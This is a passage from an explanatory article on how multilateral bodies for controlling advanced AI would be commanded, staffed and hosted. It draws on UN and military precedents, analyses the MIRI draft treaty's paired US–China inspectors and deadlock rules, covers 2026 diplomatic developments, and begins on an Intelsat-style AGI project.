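# Who commands and staffs multilateral AI enforcement bodies and compute facilities

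## The problem of who commands and staffs a multilateral AI body

A multilateral AI body is an organisation through which several states would jointly control advanced artificial intelligence. In some proposals, it sends inspectors to data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and orders a halt when a model passes an agreed limit. In others, it owns and runs a data centre itself. Neither kind of body existed in early December 2026, so most knowledge about staffing one comes from analogies with nuclear agencies, military coalitions, satellite consortia and shared laboratories. Some of these analogies are much better than others.

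In a hypothetical case, an international council votes, by the majority its treaty requires, to order a data centre to stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. The data centre is in a large state that voted against the order. Local police guard the gate, and a local utility supplies the power. The engineers work for a company registered in that state, which also owns the chips. The council has six inspectors on the site, four of them on loan from the host state (the state on whose territory a facility or headquarters stands). The treaty makes the order binding, but in practice the training run stops only if the host government tells its own people to stop it.

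### Forces and facilities

A council like this might need both an enforcement force and a compute facility, which are quite different things. An enforcement force consists of the inspectors, technical shutdown teams, or military and cyber units that act on a breach of an AI agreement. A compute facility is a data centre whose chips train or run AI models ("compute" means computing power). *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, groups 49 proposals for new AI institutions under seven models, and it also treats the enforcement of restrictions and international joint research as separate models.

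A member state's withdrawal affects a joint force and a joint facility differently. A government that dislikes a force's orders can call its own people home, leaving the other members with fewer inspectors. A facility stays where it is, under the control of whoever has the gate, the power supply and the administrators' passwords, so a host state that withdraws may well keep it.

Some plans combine an enforcement body with a compute facility, such as a draft treaty that would post American and Chinese inspectors side by side at data centres. Others focus on the facility, such as a proposal for a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. Either kind may have a lead state, which supplies most of the staff, hardware or money and usually the commander.

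*International AI Institutions* asks at the outset whether to combine several functions in one body, how far to centralise it, how formal to make it, whether it should decide by consensus or majority vote, and how to update its mandate. The imagined council could have good answers to all of these reasonable design questions and still be unable to stop the chips.

### Full command and operational control

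Armed forces have long needed precise terms for authority over borrowed personnel, and those terms also apply to multilateral AI bodies. Full command is a state's complete authority over its own people, including their pay, promotion and discipline and the right to bring them home. States keep full command when they lend troops, and NATO's glossary confines it to national services, so no alliance commander has it over another country's soldiers. A coalition commander usually gets operational control, which is limited authority to direct lent personnel for a set mission, place and time.

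In a multilateral AI body, a director with operational control could send a shutdown team to a named data centre, but could not dismiss the team's members, divert them to an unrelated task or keep them past the agreed date. Similarly, under a directive that President Clinton signed in 1994, the president may place American troops under a foreign commander's operational control but never gives up command of them.

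Everyone a state lends to the body therefore has two superiors, which causes little trouble until the two disagree. Under the articles on international organisations that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, an organisation is responsible for the conduct of lent state personnel if it had "effective control" over that conduct. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court applied this test to Dutch peacekeepers who had served under the UN flag at Srebrenica in 1995. It held the Netherlands responsible because the peacekeepers had sent several men out of the compound. A government that instructs its own technicians during an international shutdown could likewise be held responsible for what they do.

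The military analogy has an obvious weakness because soldiers must obey lawful orders, while most of the people who can run a large AI data centre work for private companies and can resign. A government can influence them through legislation, licences and security clearances, but it has nothing like full command over them unless it brings them into the armed forces.

### Borrowed staff and international staff

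Civilian organisations face the same choice when they decide how to employ their staff. A government lends seconded staff to an international body but remains their employer. International civil servants work for the body itself and may not take instructions from any government. The model for this second arrangement is Article 100 of the UN Charter, under which the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government". Under the same article, member states undertake to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to try to influence the staff. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, chiefly on merit but with due regard to recruiting from many countries.

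Both Cold War powers resisted Article 100. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, arguing that no individual could be neutral, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and non-aligned states, who could act only together. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford in 1961 that the Charter let officials have opinions and loyalties but required them to keep these from governing their work. Designs for multilateral AI bodies divide over the same question. Some rely on inspectors who serve no national government, while others assume that every inspector serves one and balance those governments against each other.

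Secondment also gives a government power over the careers of the officials it lends. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official seconded to the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and then asked the UN to keep him on. The Secretary-General let his contract lapse, reasoning that a secondment could not continue without the lending government's consent. The UN's Administrative Tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found that the Tribunal had not erred on Charter law.

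An AI agency would probably face more of this pressure than the UN Secretariat did. The people who understand the newest chips and models come from a few companies, many expect to return to those companies, and some need a national security clearance to do the work. Article 100 governs the instructions an official may take, but not who controls the official's clearance or next job.

### Host agreements and immunities

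A host agreement is the treaty or contract that sets out a body's rights, immunities and access in the host state. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, a typical example, puts the headquarters district in New York under the UN's authority and allows American officials to enter only with the Secretary-General's consent. A separate 1946 convention protects the organisation's property and archives from search and seizure, and its staff from prosecution for official acts.

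The same agreement leaves much to the host. American authorities police the boundary of the district, undertake to ensure its supply of electricity and water, and issue the visas. When the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, in 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. A data centre that draws as much power as a city cannot move like that, and its chips need spare parts and software updates from manufacturers who answer to export-control officials. Immunity would keep the host's police out of the server hall, but it would not guarantee the electricity, parts and updates that the servers need.

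### Five questions to ask of any such body

An organisation's name, flag and voting rules are poor guides to who controls it. Five plainer questions are more useful, and they apply equally to a weapons inspectorate, a reactor company and a proposed AI agency.

1. Who gives the orders? The answer should cover the last link in the chain, the person who tells a technician to act, as well as the council at the top.
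2. Who employs the staff? This includes who can promote them, recall them or end their careers.
3. Who holds the site and the hardware? Legal title, physical possession and the technical means of operating the machines may lie in three different places.
4. Who pays? A state that covers most of the budget can stop the work by doing nothing.
5. Who can halt the work or leave, and what do they take with them? A halt may come through a vote, a court, a power cut or a kill switch, a mechanism that lets an authorised party stop a data centre's chips from working.

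In the imagined case, the council has only part of an answer to the first question, two of the six inspectors under the second, and a vote under the fifth, while the host state and its company have nearly all the rest.

### Where the computing power is

Rough public figures suggest that AI computing is concentrated in two countries, which makes the imagined case matter more. If many countries had large AI data centres, a body could recruit widely and no single host could defeat it. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of about 500 AI computing clusters and found that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies, rather than governments or universities, owned about 80%. The exact shares deserve little weight in late 2026, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the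 world's total, Chinese sites are hard to count, and construction since then has been very fast. It is much safer to conclude that the United States is far ahead of China and that China is ahead of any other single country.

Those figures are by location, but the concentration is at least as high by ownership. In June 2025 the New York Times, drawing on research at Oxford University, reported that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. That is a count of sites rather than chips, but it means that data centres in third countries often have American or Chinese operators.

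Governments act on this gap between location and control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Singapore would thus be the host state of a joint facility built there, but Washington would also have authority over the facility's chips.

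Control of AI companies can matter as much as control of chips. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Anthropic complied, although AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that it did not think the security concern warranted the step. An international body might fare differently, because Anthropic is an American company with no immunities to invoke, but the case shows how quickly a state can interrupt a service that people in many countries use, without a vote among them.

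Because of this concentration, a multilateral body without the United States and China would have few important sites to inspect. If both joined, the two states that most need inspecting would also be the main hosts, the obvious source of qualified staff and probably the largest funders. The concentration could also help, because two governments can reach a bargain more easily than fifty, and a bargain between these two would cover most of the machines. But that is a reason to expect a two-state arrangement, in which the other members would have little to command.

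### The September 2026 call

The most prominent official request for a new institution is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement launched on 21 September 2026 by Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to consider founding an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states" once the capabilities of AI models pass certain thresholds.

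The first list of signatories had 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. It included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September. The list stayed open for later endorsements, but at that point the governments asking for an institution were not the ones whose territory and companies it would mainly have to deal with.

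The text does not specify who would staff or command the institution. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the text is not binding, founds no agency and sets no thresholds. Its verbs also leave the institution's powers unclear. An institution that "enables" verification might have its own inspectors, or it might only certify methods that national agencies then use. One that "convenes" states when a model crosses a threshold has no evident power to order anything. The signatories could want anything from a secretariat that hosts meetings to something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of the five questions has an answer yet. That is normal for a one-page political statement, and the vagueness probably helped to gather signatures.

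The "existing mechanisms" do not supply much of a workforce either. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their job is to assess evidence and build agreement among states, so a future inspectorate could draw on their expertise but would need to find its inspectors elsewhere.

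Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch told the news agency AWP that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the European Union and the American government to enforce existing laws, with heavy fines or prison for executives. National enforcement avoids the staffing problem because police and regulators already have one employer and one chain of command. But it gives other countries no assurance when a government prefers not to enforce its laws.

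### The US–China dialogue and the weeks after it

Within days of the call, the two largest absentees, the United States and China, made their own arrangement. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing confirmed both the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. In the statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the foreign ministry respected "the US side's wording" for the name but did not adopt it. A ministry spokesman also repeated that China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

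On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that a week later public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If each government staffs its own end, as with a military hotline, nobody needs to settle who commands whom, but neither side can check what the other reports.

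Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In Xinhua's more general account, also reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions joint staff or inspections, or makes clear whether the dialogue had held a formal session.

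On 9 November, governments and companies convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, backed a text under which developers commit to building in ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Developers would control any such switch, which would put it within reach of their home governments. By the end of a UN summit in Barbados later that month, 18 heads of state and government had signed the text, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that he asked member states to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks with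 independent oversight. The General Assembly had scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update judged that it was still unsettled who would have the power to enforce any resulting rules.

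## A treaty run by paired American and Chinese inspectors

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a full draft treaty, far more ambitious than an incident channel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely.

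MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which is why the draft treaty's restrictions are so severe. The draft is still useful to readers who doubt this, because it specifies who would sit on the council, who would be stationed in data centers and who would act against a violator. Its authors offer it as an illustration, call many of its numbers guesses and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

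### Limits on training

The draft limits the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval for runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. For further training of models older than the treaty, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

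These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the level at which the treaty would ban training. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run at the limit in late 2026 could produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Somebody would have to keep lowering the limits unless the treaty's separate restrictions on AI research stopped the trend.

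The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government had declared. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

### The Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body

The states that join the treaty form a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspicious sites. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, with divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls, incoming intelligence and so on.

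The United States and China are the council's only initial members. All the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, and either country can veto any decision of the technical body. The council could admit more members, but that would probably count as a change to the governance structure, which requires an amendment. Only the council adopts amendments, so the other parties would be bound by changes they had not voted on.

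The council appoints a Director-General to head the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Recall presumably needs consensus, like other council decisions, so neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone. But either could refuse a second term, or make the job impossible by vetoing whatever the technical body decided. The draft has no counterpart to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars UN staff from taking instructions from governments, and it leaves open whether the technical body's staff would be international civil servants or secondees.

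If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research, without waiting for the council. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A single member may be able to veto it sooner, though the text is not quite clear. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies, and according to the commentary these rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". The emergency power covers only rules, so a Director-General could ban a class of training runs overnight but would have no troops or shutdown team to enforce the ban.

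Only council members contribute to the regular budget, on a scale the council sets, so at first the United States and China would pay for everything. Other states would pay nothing for the inspectorate but would have none of the influence that large contributors usually have. Either country could also deprive the technical body of funds by refusing to agree on a budget.

### A training run in Brazil

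Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty and one of its universities wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is five times the Monitored Threshold and a twentieth of the level at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 100 of them would finish the run in just under six days. The run would go through the following steps.

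1. The university's 100 chips are already in a declared facility, because they exceed the limit of 16. Brazil lists them in a register that it updates every 90 days, and the technical body chooses the means of checking their use, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or power meters.
2. Before training starts, Brazil reports the run to the technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the material under supervision, either at the site or through a secure channel, and a log records their access. They can ask for further documents and can refuse the run if Brazil gives them too little access.
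3. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the university may make during training.
4. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the facility, check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's whitelist. Both sides must approve in writing before training may start, and either can refuse or demand modifications. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices away with them.
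5. During the run, the technical body can monitor progress and request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause for as long as it thinks necessary.
6. After the run, the technical body can require tests, which its own officials carry out. It also shares information about the run with the United States and China.

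Brazil keeps the building, the chips and the finished model, but it cannot decide whether the run starts, which methods the university uses or when a paused run resumes. Article IV gives Brazil no say in the choice of inspectors, sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to give reasons. Brazil could complain to the Executive Council, but the council's two members are the governments that sent the inspectors. The technical body can grant exemptions for activities such as medical technology, with a presumption of approval for runs of this size, but the United States and China can veto those too.

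Brazil could let the university start anyway, since nothing in this procedure physically locks the chips, but doing so would be dangerous for Brazil. Under Article II, unauthorised development that violates the limits in Article IV counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. It is debatable whether a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP violates a limit or only skips a procedure, but a state that preferred the stricter reading would have an argument for using force.

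The procedure also applies to the United States and China. An American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature for a run of the same size in Texas, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's signature for one in Guizhou. This makes the plan more reciprocal than it first appears, but also much harder to sell in Washington and Beijing. Both governments would have a say over training in other countries, such as Brazil, which would have no say over training in the United States or China.

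### Inspections of suspected sites

Resident inspectors see only the sites that governments declare. Article X relies mainly on national intelligence for the rest. The parties monitor and inspect with "their own capabilities", including their intelligence services, while the technical body sets standards and collects the results. Each party promises not to interfere with the others' satellites and other remote sensors or hide activities from them. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

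The United States and China also each run a separate verification effort. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. No other party has a right to the complete file. The arrangement for AI researchers is similar. Americans and Chinese would conduct the interviews and serve as auditors inside high-risk organisations, and the technical body would coordinate.

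A state with credible information about a secret site can request a challenge inspection. If the council agrees by consensus, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. Each party's territory can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

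This procedure might work well against Brazil if the United States and China both wanted the inspection. Against China it would probably fail at the outset, because China would have to vote for an inspection of itself. Even if it did, it could then reject individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Requiring consensus to start an inspection removes much of the threat for the United States and China, the two states with the most chips.

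Under Article XI, a party that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. No rule excludes a council member from judging its own case, and the draft treaty does not provide for a court, so nobody could give a ruling if the United States and China accused each other of cheating.

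### National forces and Protective Actions

The draft uses the term "Protective Actions" for forcible measures against a project that is building, or is about to build, superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These measures include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The target may be a party, a non-party or a private group. Except in emergencies, a state should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

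Under the draft, national forces would almost certainly carry out these measures. Article XII says that "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. The council may recommend an action beforehand and must review it afterwards, but the acting state needs no authorisation. That state may also decide for itself that the threat has ended. The draft creates no joint force, names no commander and has no procedure for handing over operational control of national units, so each state would command its own soldiers and hackers throughout.

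The acting state must still publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. In return, other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can impose the remedies in Article XI. But such a finding apparently needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against their own strikes, while a smaller party that bombed a data centre could not.

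The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments and lawyers reject its use against a distant threat. A treaty cannot remove the rights of states that never joined it, and the Charter prevails over treaties that conflict with it. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those cases show that states sometimes act this way, but they are poor evidence that other states would accept it or that it would end a programme for good.

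Article VII lists, among possible verification methods, hardware that would let the council disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance. This mechanism would need both members' consent, and Scher and colleagues do not think current chips are secure enough for it. Until it exists, shutdowns depend on data centre operators, who must turn off any chips whose activity the technical body cannot determine. Inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off.

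A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must either move its large clusters and chip-making equipment to a place under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The draft formally removes the host state's usual advantage of keeping the machines when it withdraws, but this would be difficult to enforce. A state that refused to give up its chips would face sanctions or an attack, and it is hard to see who would attack the United States or China.

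### The case for national inspectors

Scher and colleagues rely on national inspectors instead of an independent agency because Washington and Beijing do not trust each other, and neither would stake its survival on another organisation's assurance that its rival was complying. An American inspector who reports to Washington gives the US government evidence it can judge for itself, and a Chinese inspector does the same for Beijing. Pairing them also means that if one inspector misses something or lies, the other may still catch it.

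Cost and secrecy both favor national verification. The two governments already have satellites, signals intelligence and networks of informants, and building an equally capable intelligence service inside an international body would be unprecedented, according to the paper. States may also be more willing to share a secret when they can control where it goes. National verification lets them keep their existing methods and give up as little autonomy as possible.

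The American–Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles are good precedents for inspection between two rivals. They made each side responsible for checking the other, and inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. But those inspectors mostly counted and measured weapons and did not sign off on the other side's daily industrial work. Approving a training run requires judging code in a field that changes every few months, and an unsure inspector would have strong reason to refuse.

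The argument is much weaker for third countries. Rival inspectors balance each other only where their governments' interests differ. Each government might want to know if the other was cheating, but both might also be happy to see a Brazilian or Indian competitor wait six months for approval. The draft does not include an inspector from a third country at each site or a deadline after which silence counts as consent, either of which would reduce this risk.

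### What happens in a deadlock

Since so much requires agreement between Washington and Beijing, what happens when they disagree depends on the draft's default. The table follows the most natural reading of the text.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both | The run does not start |
| Pause a run already under way | Technical body, subject to either's veto | The run continues |
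| Keep an emergency change to the thresholds | Both | The change lapses after 30 days at the latest |
| Hold a challenge inspection | Both | No inspection takes place |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | Both | The council makes no finding |
| Recall the Director-General | Both | The Director-General stays |
| Take a Protective Action | Only the acting state | The action can go ahead |

Deadlock is fairly safe for new training, which cannot start without both signatures. It is much less safe for enforcement, because a dispute would halt inspections, rulings and emergency limits while leaving each state free to use force. A serious dispute would therefore push the parties away from the council and towards unilateral action.

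The draft treaty gives its council only two vetoes, compared with five in the UN Security Council, so that it can move fast. But those vetoes belong to the two states most likely to disagree. Reversing some of the defaults would help more than keeping the number of vetoes small. Emergency limits could stay in force until both members voted to lift them, and a challenge inspection could go ahead unless both voted against it. However, these changes would remove the veto that is supposed to make the treaty acceptable to Washington and Beijing.

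### States without a vote

The objection to rule by two powers is partly about fairness and partly about supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Under Article VI, sales of chip-making equipment from one party to another need the council's consensus. Even if the Netherlands joined the treaty and obeyed every rule, it would still need American and Chinese permission for ASML to ship a machine to Japan.

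Taiwan's position is even more awkward, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This could give inspectors access, but Taiwan would have no voice in decisions about its largest industry.

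Other states have a small role. Each party has a representative in the division that classifies AI research as controlled or prohibited. The council can invite selected states to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. All parties can attend a review conference every three years. The paper also predicts that some states will join for the practical benefits, because only members could own large clusters or buy chips without a presumption of refusal.

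Their main reply, however, is that power over AI is already unequal. Other countries have no vote today on what American and Chinese companies train, and under the draft each of the two powers could at least stop the other. That would be a real gain for a country that fears superintelligence and distrusts both powers, but much less attractive to one that mainly wants to build its own AI industry.

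China's public statements do not fit a two-state council very well either. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi calling for "a consensus-based global governance framework" in July 2026. MIRI collected the quotation as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate, which it probably is. But because Beijing prefers the UN, a council with one American and one Chinese seat would be hard to present to developing countries as global governance.

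### Espionage

An inspector who can judge whether code is legal can also learn from it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The draft's safeguards include supervised access, access logs, a ban on removing data, and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, but none of these stops a trained engineer from remembering a clever method. Third countries would be especially exposed, because the technical body must pass everything it holds to the American and Chinese verification efforts, which build on the two states' intelligence services. The weapons inspections in Iraq showed that governments may use inspectors as spies.

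The US government is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into American training facilities when it already objects to Chinese companies collecting the outputs of American models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models in this way. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and Beijing called the charge groundless.

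Technical methods might reduce how much an inspector has to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for one state to gain confidence that another is following the rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work suggests that AI systems could classify what chips are doing, or evaluate a model, without leaking sensitive data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme that combines special-purpose verification devices inside data centres with a separate data centre that all sides have checked and that can run privacy-preserving computations. In principle, the separate data centre could examine confidential records and report only whether somebody had broken a rule.

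The idea has support in China too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.)

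These methods cannot yet replace people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification and concludes that states will not be able to check compliance with confidence until researchers make significant progress on the problems it lists. Scher and colleagues agree that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Even a mature system would need people to build and install the devices and staff the shared data centre, and a state that worries about foreign inspectors would have reason to worry about foreign technicians too.

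### Who would employ the inspectors

The draft gives no headcount, but its timetable implies a large staff. Monitoring would begin on the first day at every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those above 1,000, and by day 100 at those above 100. Each facility that trained mid-sized models would need both American and Chinese inspectors who could read training code.

Judging by their present institutions, neither government has such a workforce. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broad authority over its technology companies, but it divides their supervision among several ministries and regulators instead of giving it to a single specialised agency. Money could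 fix part of this quickly, but the shortage of people is harder to fix because most of the qualified engineers work for the companies that would be inspected.

The inspectors' work has probably also grown since 2025. The draft treaty concentrates on training because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report from IFP, a Washington think tank. If models can now do much of that research, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a new training run.

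Domestic practice also lags behind the draft. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese AI lab during development, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive has proposed such evaluators, but federal rules do not require them. The MIRI draft would have both countries admit a rival's officials before either provides by law for independent evaluators of its own.

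Several American analysts therefore propose more limited cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject an arms-control model and want the bilateral dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he too describes as modest. If each government supervises only its own companies, nobody has to decide who commands a joint inspectorate, but neither side can independently check the other.

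Scher and colleagues also expect their treaty to come in stages. In their hypothetical sequence, the two governments first make joint declarations and start research on verification. They then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later test inspection methods and establish the institution. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. IFP recommends another, that Washington use the dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Either step would be useful even without a treaty.

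### The November 2026 verification paper

The newest joint work by scholars from both countries is also cautious. On 24 November 2026, twelve American, Chinese and other authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. In their abstract, they aim to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims a state could check. They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary, and stress that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

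The abstract does not assign inspections to national officials, an international agency or private evaluators. It leaves "mutually acceptable arrangements" to further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry. It therefore falls well short of proposing a treaty that requires both American and Chinese officials to sign off before a Brazilian university can train a model.

The choice among the three approaches would still affect who needs to be on site. Judging by their names, oversight depends most on people with access, proof on mathematics that either side can check remotely, and infrastructure on equipment inside the data centre. A state that accepted only proofs might need few foreign inspectors, while one that relied on equipment would have to trust whoever made and maintained it. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss research and development that both countries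 could trust. If American and Chinese engineers built and tested the equipment together, each government would have less reason to suspect a back door, and both would gain some of the trained staff an inspectorate would need.

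## Intelsat and the proposal for an AGI project built like it

Under the MIRI treaty, two rival governments would stop each other, and everyone else, from training dangerous models. Under other proposals, allied governments would build the most powerful models themselves and share ownership. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The most detailed of these plans copies Intelsat, the consortium of states that set up the first global communications satellite system in the 1960s. The United States dominated Intelsat at first and then, unusually, accepted a smaller role.

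### An American company as manager

The United States could have built a satellite system alone but chose not to. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar for the Oxford research group Forethought, explains why. The country was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and its leaders wanted a quick success that would also spread American influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private monopoly under the telephone company AT&T, which had little reason to serve poor countries.

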